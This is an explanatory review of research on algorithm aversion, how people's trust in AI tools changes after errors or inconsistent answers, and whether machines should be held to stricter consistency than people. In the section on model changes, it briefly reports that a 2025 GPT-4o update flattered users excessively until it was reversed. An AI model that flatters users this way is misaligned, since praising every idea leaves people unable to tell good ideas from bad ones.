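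Participants would have earned slightly more by using the model's forecasts, an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38 for their own.

In the second experiment, all participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the bonus rule varied. The next two experiments replaced the applicants with American states, which participants ranked by number of departing airline passengers. On this task, the model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. The last experiment used the business school applicants again, but participants chose between the model and an earlier participant.

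In all four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts, which were worse, didn't significantly reduce bets on the human. Kluver, in a review also called *Algorithm Aversion*, says around 60–70% of people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with around 20–40% of those who had.

Those ranges fit the business-school task better than the airline one. The published test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts lowered the share choosing the model by about 41 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the last, but by only 13 to 16 in the two airline experiments. The effect was smallest where the model had the largest advantage, which suggests that people take some account of how good a model is.

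Even so, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, these people were still clearly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the other, the first airline experiment, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### What happened to people's confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). This table compares the control group with the people who saw both sets of forecasts.

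| Experiment | Model: control | Model: saw both | Human: control | Human: saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airlines, first | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Airlines, repeat | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Business school, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the model fell each time, while confidence in the human stayed about the same or rose. This is the main evidence that people forgive humans more readily, but other answers from the same participants complicate that conclusion.

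Much of the confidence that people lost in the model was unjustified to begin with. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth. People who saw both sets of forecasts, including 15 by the model, guessed 37%. The real figure was about 18%, so even they overestimated the model.

They also lowered their expectations of themselves. In the repeat of the airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 16.7. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 15.8 and 8.6. Both expectations fell by almost half but were still far above the true figures of 6.0 and 2.2. By this measure, people were no harder on the model than on themselves. Their expectations of the model fell further in absolute terms because they started higher.

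The bets show more clearly that people treated the model more harshly. After seeing its errors, people were on average at least about as confident in the model as in the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Even people who rated the two equally usually chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. The model won a majority only among people who thought it was better than the human.

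The experiments don't show whether people would react differently to identical mistakes by a person and a model, because the model and the humans made different errors, and the humans' were larger. No group saw a perfect model either, so the effect of seeing the model err can't be separated from the effect of seeing it perform. In the first experiment, about a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts did at least as well as the model over the 15 applicants, so they had some reason to rely on their own forecasts.

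People also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that in later experiments people liked a model much more if they could adjust its forecasts by up to 5 points, and didn't necessarily lose confidence when the adjusted forecasts turned out wrong. The experiments lasted about 20 minutes, and he wondered what would happen with a tool people use for months, such as a driving app.

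### Flawless or broken

One explanation for a sharp loss of confidence is that people think of machines as either flawless or broken. Psychologists call this set of expectations about machines the perfect automation schema. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues divide it into high initial expectations and little forgiveness after a failure. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that people often credit algorithms with near-perfect performance, and Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) found that people excuse mistakes by humans more readily than equivalent mistakes by machines.

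The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests a reason in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015). If people assume that an algorithm follows simple, fixed rules, they may take an error as evidence that the rules are bad. They can attribute a person's error to other causes, such as tiredness or bad luck, and hope for better next time.

This reasoning is sound for a payroll program, because a wrong tax rate will produce the same error every month. It works badly for forecasts, because even the best possible forecast of a student's career will often be wrong. So much depends on events nobody can foresee that an error is weak evidence of a bad formula.

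Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire to find out who holds this schema. One set of questions measured high expectations of automation, and another measured all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work. In two studies, people answered the questions, used imperfect automated aids and rated their trust. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations didn't. The two traits were also only weakly related, so the researchers concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

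If that is right, warning people that a tool makes mistakes may do little good unless they also accept that an imperfect tool can be useful. But Gibson and colleagues point out that answers to questions on the questionnaire meant to measure the same trait didn't agree well. Their updated version fixed this, but predicted people's trust and intentions to rely on a system about as well as the old one.

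The schema doesn't describe everyone's view of every machine. The control group in the airline experiment had very high expectations of the model, but they still expected it to get the exact rank wrong for 20 of 50 states. Most people also keep checking weather forecasts after seeing many wrong ones. In Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, participants used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. They reported high trust in it whether it was right 90% or 70% of the time, though accuracy made some difference.

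Rieger and colleagues propose the opposite idea, an imperfect automation schema, in which people expect machines to have flaws. They tested forgiveness more directly than a comparison of overall trust would, and found that people forgave human and AI advisers to about the same extent. This counts against the idea that people always punish machines more.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

An error on an easy task may be especially damaging to trust because, as Vafa and colleagues found, people tend to assume the machine will fail at harder tasks too. Participants in two target-detection experiments seem to have reasoned this way. When their automated aid made errors on easy targets, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and they performed worse themselves.

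Errors on easy tasks are also easier to notice. A doctor can see that a chatbot has miscounted the pills in a photograph, but may not spot an equally serious mistake about a rare disease. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, trust fell slightly more when the aid failed on a picture that the person had recognised without help, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

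*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people less willing to use today's AI tools. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw 10 diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

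Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error made little difference to bids. People who had seen easy errors bid 23 cents on average and people who had seen hard ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But easy errors lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, as measured by a questionnaire before and after the task.

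Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to matter more because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. They suggest that the errors may have followed too clear a pattern to have that effect. A user who sees a tool fail only on the simplest diagrams can learn the rule, however odd it is. People rely on calculators even though no human is so good at arithmetic and so bad at everything else. If this explanation is right, easy errors do the most damage when they seem unpredictable, as when a model that has just solved a hard problem miscounts some mugs.

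Seeing five errors also lowered people's bids less than the errors justified. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90% of the time should have bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should have bid up to 25. The gap between the groups would then have been 20 cents, but it was only 6.

But people who had seen only one error bid far less than 45 cents. That single error may have caused most of the loss of trust, but the experiment can't show this because no group saw a perfect tool. Participants also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

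### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from algorithms. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them some advice and let them change their answer. They then calculated how far each person had moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then read advice and could revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was 1 pound too low. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other participants.

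The same thing happened when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and how attractive a stranger would find a potential date (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

None of these participants had seen the algorithm make errors, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had. For a direct comparison, Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the first airline experiment, in which nobody saw any forecasts before choosing. This time 66% chose the model's forecasts over their own, and in a new version 88% chose them over another participant's.

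The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. People can start with a preference for algorithms and lose it after seeing them err, and Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups never preferred the human. Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton that the team had expected people to dislike algorithms at first and then accept them after seeing how well they performed, but the results were the reverse. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, as Logg and colleagues complain.

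Whether people have seen errors can't explain every result, though. Logg and colleagues also cite work by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred a computer's answers to logic problems after seeing it make mistakes.

Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is reluctance to take anyone's advice. People usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although going halfway would make them more accurate on average. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice from an AI tool as "algorithm aversion", and reports rates of 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% among military cadets. These rates alone can't show aversion to algorithms, because the same people might have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

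### Who the human is

The results also depend on which human the machine is compared with, and people seem to favour themselves most. In a study by Logg and colleagues, the share of people choosing the model was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was their own forecast rather than a stranger's, even though both groups had about the same confidence in the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves.

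Their second experiment may help explain why. Some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5. These participants were less likely to choose the model because they were more confident in their own forecasts, not because they were less confident in the model's.

The human's expertise matters too. In one experiment that Logg and colleagues cite, people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. They may have distrusted computers, or reasonably believed that doctors know more about operations. Studies that compare an algorithm with a random participant avoid this problem, but they are weak evidence of how a hospital's patients will react.

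Experts may be the least willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues asked 70 American national security professionals to make forecasts about subjects such as cyber attacks and Brexit. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

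### Personal and impersonal tasks

Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans, covering more than 82,000 responses. They found that people tend to prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to the individual (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Fraud detection meets both conditions, but therapy and job interviews don't, because people want someone to recognise what is unusual about them.

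Participants in the dating experiment were predicting a stranger's taste, so they had nothing personal at stake. They might have been less impressed by an algorithm that chose their own dates, so the experiment may not be a real exception, even though attraction is a very personal subject.

This analysis helps explain why some people prefer a human to a machine, but it doesn't settle which they forgive more readily. A patient who wants a human doctor because she thinks her case is unusual hasn't yet seen either the doctor or the AI make a mistake.

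There is especially little evidence from language models on this point. Most earlier experiments used tools that gave a number or a choice between a few options, while a chatbot also explains itself. Its explanation might reveal that it doesn't understand the subject, or it might regain the trust of a user who should have stopped relying on it. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations is still unknown.

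### The hope of a perfect answer

Some people may choose a human because humans are inconsistent. Chicago Booth describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people cared much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small error than about the difference between two large errors. Given two models with the same average performance, they preferred the one more likely to be almost exactly right, even though it was also more likely to be badly wrong.

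That preference isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier repair example, the rule had the lower mean squared error, but only the experts ever came within 5 hours of the right answer.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were more likely to choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's when the outcome was harder to predict. Many recognised that the algorithm was better on average but thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. The same reasoning could slow the adoption of self-driving cars that are safer on average than human drivers.

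This can't fully explain the 2015 results. In those experiments, every group asked about both forecasters thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, including groups in which most people bet on the human.

### Who learns from mistakes

People may also forgive a human because they expect the human to improve. In four of the 2015 experiments, participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that people wrongly assume a human won't keep making the same errors.

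The forecasts from the second experiment support him. All 206 participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answer after each one. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the 10 forecasts that followed. The model's average error was 22.6 both times. The participants had been right that the model wouldn't improve, but they hardly improved either.

Those experiments didn't vary what people believed about learning, so they can't show that the belief causes people to forgive. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce their aversion. People would be easier to convince about modern AI than about a fixed formula, but they could then become too forgiving. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning system has a better chance of being nearly perfect than a fixed formula with the same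 record.

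## How people react when an AI tool gives different answers

When Anthropic asked users of its model Claude what worried them about AI, more of them raised unreliability than anything else. In one week of December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries discussed their hopes and fears with an AI interviewer. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 26.7% raised unreliability, 22.3% jobs and the economy, and 21.9% human autonomy.

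At some point in the interview, 37% of people said that unreliable answers get in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those people had experienced this themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability, but lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had already helped them make better decisions.

These figures don't show how many people mind when an answer changes. Anthropic's category covers invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking. One researcher complained of answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong". The people interviewed also liked AI enough to keep using it. When Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms, the most common concerns were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

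### Ratings, use and judgement

The claim that inconsistency erodes trust could mean that users rate the tool lower, that they use it less, or that they get better at judging when to follow it. Better judgement can look like lost trust even though the user benefits. Suppose a tool answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, and a user who used to follow every answer now ignores 20 of them, so her use of the tool falls by a fifth. If she picks those 20 at random, she will reject about 16 right answers to avoid about 4 wrong ones. If she picks the 20 wrong answers, she will avoid all of the tool's mistakes without losing any right answers.

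People's trust in an AI tool can fall without a matching change in how much they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) studied 26 people who used two versions of an AI tool that answers questions about research papers. One version showed the evidence for each claim. People trusted the language model less when they could see the evidence, but didn't rely on it significantly less. Some were short of time, which may have stopped them from acting on their doubts.

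*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports how users said their trust had changed because of hallucinations, the facts that language models invent. Trust hadn't changed for 49% of users, while 20% had lost a little and 31% had lost a lot. Some of the last group seem to have learned about hallucinations from the survey, which included an example. Other users said their trust depended on the situation. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with an important question on a subject they knew nothing about.

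### Conflicting answers side by side

Someone who gets only one answer can't tell that the tool might have given another. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested how people react when they can see that answers vary. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After guessing, each person read one, two or three passages that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

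People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. The lower rating was warranted, since at least one of the passages had to be wrong. People who read only wrong passages had even more reason to lower their rating, but the passages gave them no sign of the errors.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. When three passages conflicted, the AI's answer was the one that two of them gave. This table shows totals across the study's groups.

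| AI's answer | One passage, or all agreed | Three passages that conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
| Wrong | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

Conflicting answers made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so they did not get noticeably better at judging when to use it. The groups were small, though, so a moderate improvement in judgement could have gone undetected.

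The researchers report that conflict also improved people's understanding, at least when they read two passages. This is less certain than the effect on ratings, because average comprehension scores were similar with and without conflict, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the share of correct passages and other factors. Passages in this experiment could conflict only if some were right and some were wrong, so the effects of conflict and correctness are hard to separate.

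When shown three passages, many people seem to have sided with the majority. Like majority voting by a program, this works only if the tool is usually right about the question. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes a puzzle on which siding with the majority would have failed. Clarissa must have an elder brother, because she has a brother and is the youngest in her family, while Keira can't have one because she is the oldest in hers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 ten times which woman had an elder brother, eight of the replies they displayed together began by naming Keira.

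Swoopes and colleagues gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions. Everyone saw a single reply, ten replies, and ten replies with the similarities highlighted in colour. Questionnaire ratings of trust, effort and how human the model seemed did not differ significantly between the three displays. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

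In interviews, the same participants interpreted variation in very different ways. One who saw the puzzle reasonably concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought varied replies showed how much the model knew. A third found variation more human, because someone who is asked for advice ten times wouldn't repeat the same words.

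Several participants took agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". That person had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and the model was right. The same habit would have led them to accept errors from the small model that chose the same wrong option on 77 exam questions.

### Contradictions within a single answer

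A chatbot normally gives one reply at a time, but that reply may contradict itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a chatbot is asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot answers yes, then gives Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes the share about half.

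Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults answer eight difficult factual questions each, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and the researchers varied whether it gave an explanation and links to sources. Three of the twelve explanations they had prepared for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

| Theta's wrong answer came with | People who gave the same answer |
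|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% |
| No explanation | About 73% |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | 69.7% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but contradictions in them roughly cancelled that effect. The loss of trust was warranted because all of these answers were wrong. It also improved results, as 30.3% of people answered correctly after a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% after a consistent one. Still, about seven in ten accepted the wrong answer even though the contradictory explanation was a reason to reject it.

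The experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers, since none of the explanations for right answers contained any. The researchers also didn't choose at random which explanations would contain contradictions, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in ways that made people more likely to disagree with Theta.

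There is better evidence that links to sources improve people's judgement, because the researchers added the links at random. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Contradictory passages about Nobel laureates reduced agreement with both right and wrong answers.

People's beliefs about language models may affect how they respond to contradictions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI tool called Theta. They relied less on its inconsistent replies, following them about 62% of the time. Those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines followed them 57% of the time.

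Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, which sometimes changed its answer during a conversation. When one participant asked whether Tesla had launched its first car before Dropbox was founded, ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant kept asking questions until the details made sense, and reached the right answer.

Asking follow-up questions reassured participants more often than it changed their answers. When they repeated each task with suggested questions, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, they gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8, and some said they were more confident because the answer had been repeated.

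### The same help in a different style

A chatbot's answers can also vary in ways that have little to do with whether they are correct. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, gave 31 graduate students verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot that the researchers secretly controlled. The style of its replies changed from one question to the next, with some standard and others lengthy, unstructured or ambiguous.

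Students who noticed more inconsistency said it had damaged their trust more (a correlation of 0.617) and were more likely to say it had harmed their learning. But neither loss of trust nor perceived harm was related to how many questions they got right.

The researchers warn that people may abandon effective tools because they don't trust them. Their results are compatible with that but don't show it, because the study measured students' opinions of the chatbot, not whether they stopped using it. Both measures in the main correlation also come from the same questionnaire, so students who disliked the chatbot might have rated it badly on everything. In a group of 31, a correlation has to be about 0.35 or more to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship between trust and accuracy.

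Whether the students were right to trust the tool less depends on what they meant by trust. Unstructured replies are harder to use, and 86% of the students said that such replies made the material harder to understand, so it was fair to rate the tool lower for convenience. They would have needed some evidence of errors to justify rating it lower for accuracy.

### Advisers that were always wrong

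If variation can warn users, errors may be harder to notice in a tool that is always wrong than in one that is sometimes wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice when a tool is always wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size.

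Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

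The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In the third, the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students got this feedback. They also made it harder for the adviser to change students' minds on the last question. In the first two experiments, students felt unsure about this question, but in the third they had answered it correctly and were, on average, 95% confident. This table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

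| Last question | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student right and confident (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student right and confident (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the adviser much less if it had been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference (38% versus 48%). Students without feedback had no way to find out whether an adviser was always wrong, so they could not know to choose the other answer on two-option questions.

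In experiment 3, some people in another group got only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier ones had been right, and 6% did if the earlier ones had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the AI more persuasive but didn't help people recognise a bad adviser.

Trusting an adviser because of its good record could also mislead people. In experiment 3, the adviser was wrong about the last question for everyone, so the 67% who followed it after it had given four right answers switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their trust was reasonable given the evidence they had, but four right answers can't rule out a wrong answer to the fifth question.

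### Doubts that didn't change behaviour

Students' ratings of an adviser reflected its errors more than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the last question. Some might have switched anyway because they were unsure of their own answer, but 61% was more than the researchers expected by chance. In the second experiment, students without feedback correctly judged that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors, but followed good and bad advisers equally.

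Students even resisted some of the bad advice. When an adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions of that experiment, the helpful adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. But students who had rejected the unhelpful adviser's arguments on questions they felt sure about still trusted it as much as ever on a question they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

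A change of answer was a much clearer sign that the AI's original answer was wrong. The AI abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend in about 4% of conversations. When it initially disagreed with the participant, it won them over in 71% of conversations where it kept its answer, but only 8% where it changed it. All but one of these reversals happened while it was arguing for a wrong answer, so people who stopped trusting its original answer were almost always right to do so.

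That might not hold for an ordinary chatbot. The model in these experiments was instructed to defend false claims, some of which were hard to defend. A chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects would also abandon right answers, so its reversals would be little help in deciding which answer to believe.

### Human advisers with the same record

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 263 decision-makers were recruited online, and all got feedback. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with a fellow participant. The adviser had been right about either all or half of the first four questions.

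| Adviser | Right four times | Right twice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% followed its last answer | 55% followed its last answer |
| Human | 51% followed their last answer | 45% followed their last answer |

People followed the AI 35 percentage points less often when its record was mixed than when it was perfect. For the human, the drop was only 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People still followed the AI with the mixed record slightly more often than the human with the perfect one, so the AI's larger drop is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion. Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%.

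Jones and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people see language models as more deterministic than humans and so treat a model's past answers as a better guide to its next one than a person's would be. If so, people are applying to chatbots an expectation better suited to software such as a payroll program.

Another explanation is that the human advisers argued badly. They were ordinary participants whom the researchers had told to defend one answer, often against their own opinion. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Someone who learns that an adviser was right but remembers a nonsensical argument may think the adviser was just lucky. A good record would probably have helped a doctor or an engineer more.

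The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those with the AI, 94% guessed correctly, perhaps because it wrote long messages quickly, but about half of those with a human also thought they were talking to an AI. The results therefore reflect what the advisers wrote more than people's attitudes to humans and machines.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and each had only five conversations, all in one session. Someone who uses a chatbot for work has more reason to check its answers and many more chances to find out when it was wrong. Some mistakes, such as bad career advice, may still take years to show.

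### When a familiar model changes

In most of these experiments, people saw the different answers within an hour. Ordinary users see one answer at a time and may not remember last month's well enough to compare. The best-documented cases of many users noticing a change involve two updates to ChatGPT in 2025.

In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used model, and it began to flatter users excessively. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users called it unusable and that OpenAI reversed the change after a week. Users were right to lose trust in the model, because one that praises every idea can't help them tell good ideas from bad ones.

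In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed many users' access to GPT-4o. The company had promoted the new model's programming ability and lower rate of hallucinations, but many people wanted the old one back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep it. In about 13% of them, users mentioned depending on GPT-4o for practical reasons, such as having built it into their work. Other users objected to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

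*Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that in Reddit communities for people with AI companions, posts about model changes jumped after the release, while posts sharing creative work fell. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments, including some from people who grieved for the old model as a lost friend. It also quotes one user who found that the new model sometimes contradicted itself, and another who found it better than the old one at some tasks but behind competitors at others.

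Complaints about sudden changes continued with later models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who said that GPT-5.1 had been broken all day, returning nonsense in ten seconds for tasks that normally took a minute.

These posts show that people notice when a familiar tool changes and that some mind a great deal. The posts are poor evidence of how the average user reacts, because people who were pleased or indifferent had little reason to join a campaign. They also mix several complaints. Someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth, someone who resents having no choice and someone whose work now contains more errors may all say that they no longer trust the company.

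If GPT-5 did invent fewer facts, users had no good reason to rate it as less accurate than GPT-4o, but they did have a reason to be more careful with it. A person who has used a tool for a year knows roughly where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. A new model can therefore be more accurate and still make more work for an experienced user until she learns its weak points.

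Posts are even weaker evidence of how people use a tool than of how they rate it. One Reddit user who called GPT-5 a disaster had found the older models in the settings and gone back to them. Only usage records would show how many others did the same, gave up on ChatGPT, or complained and carried on as before.

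## Whether automated systems should be more consistent than people

Someone who complains that a chatbot has changed its answer is asking for something that people seldom ask of a doctor. The complaint rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who makes decisions about people should treat like cases alike.
2. It costs less to make a machine consistent than to make people consistent.
3. A machine that varies does more harm than a person who varies.
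4. Making a machine more consistent does no harm in itself.

If all four are true, automated systems should be more consistent than people. The first three hold with qualifications, but the fourth is false for some important uses.

### Treating like cases alike

Two patients with the same findings should get the same risk category. But whether two cases are alike depends on the purpose of the decision. Equal marks give two students equal claims to a mathematics prize, but not to a grant for students from poor families. Judging whether a decision-maker has been inconsistent therefore requires knowing what the decision is for, and people are sometimes unsure of that.

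In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Cox (2026) calls this kind of doubt normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what one ought to do. In one of her examples, a self-driving car must hit either five people or one. Even if its sensors established exactly who would be hurt and how badly, its designers could still be unsure what it should do.

Some legal scholars hold that people have a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, but no right to a human one. Cox objects that this assumes somebody knows which decision is better, and that designers who don't know can build in a rule without considering how much is at stake if it's wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that fairness allows her to refuse a family emergency housing. If refusing them wrongly would be far worse than housing them wrongly, she has good reason to house them. A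 program that always followed the more likely view would turn away every such family.

Cox therefore asks whether to settle such doubts with one rule for many cases or separately in each case. She thinks a general rule is probably right for cars, because nobody has time to deliberate before a crash. In court, the purpose may be to work through hard cases. She doesn't claim to have a general answer.

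This is a good reason for a court not to fix every answer in advance, but it doesn't justify a tool giving two answers to the same file. A judge who departs from an earlier ruling may have thought harder about the question, but when a language model's answer changes because the software drew a different random number, the change doesn't reflect any further thought. A tool can also be consistent about uncertain cases, for instance by reporting every time that the question is open and a person should decide it.

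The principle is therefore stronger for identical cases than for merely similar ones. It applies equally to judges, so by itself it gives no reason to expect more of machines.

### What consistency costs

One reason to expect more consistency from machines than from people is that it is cheaper to check. If a second run of a model cost 2 cents and a second reading by a professional cost $20, checking 10,000 cases would cost $200 with the model and $200,000 with people. If the model's two answers differed in 500 cases, a professional could read just those for another $10,000.

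Faults may also be easier to correct. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that discrimination might be easier to find and remove when all firms hire with one algorithm, because the results depend directly on one ranking of applicants. When each firm uses its own algorithm, the results depend on how the different rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

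Making a model consistent still has drawbacks, since repeatable computation can slow a server down and majority voting multiplies the number of runs. Consistency also isn't the same as good judgement. Suppose a model is right about 900 patients in 1,000, and a hospital can either make its answers repeatable or make 950 of them right, but not both. The hospital should normally choose the second, because 50 more patients would get a correct answer.

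Owners can easily measure how much their tools vary and remove variation where a written rule determines the answer, so it is reasonable to expect them to do both. This doesn't justify making a tool less accurate to make it more repeatable.

### Scale and accountability

A popular chatbot answers far more questions than any doctor, but this alone doesn't make its variation more harmful. If 1,000 human advisers each answer 1,000 questions and make random errors 1% of the time, they give 10,000 wrong answers. A model that answers all million questions with the same error rate also gives 10,000 wrong answers, so each person who asks faces the same risk.

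The number of people a system serves matters more when its errors happen at the same time. A tired doctor affects only her own patients, while a bad update can make a model worse for every user on the same day. This is a strong reason to demand consistency between versions of a model, but a weaker reason to demand it between runs of the same version.

Another difference is that a patient can ask a doctor why she changed her mind. A chatbot will also offer reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. Cox says people want an "aligned explanation" from a decision-maker, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that led to it. She doubts that even honest judges can generally provide one. A judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about what she ought to do may write an opinion that doesn't fully reflect how she decided.

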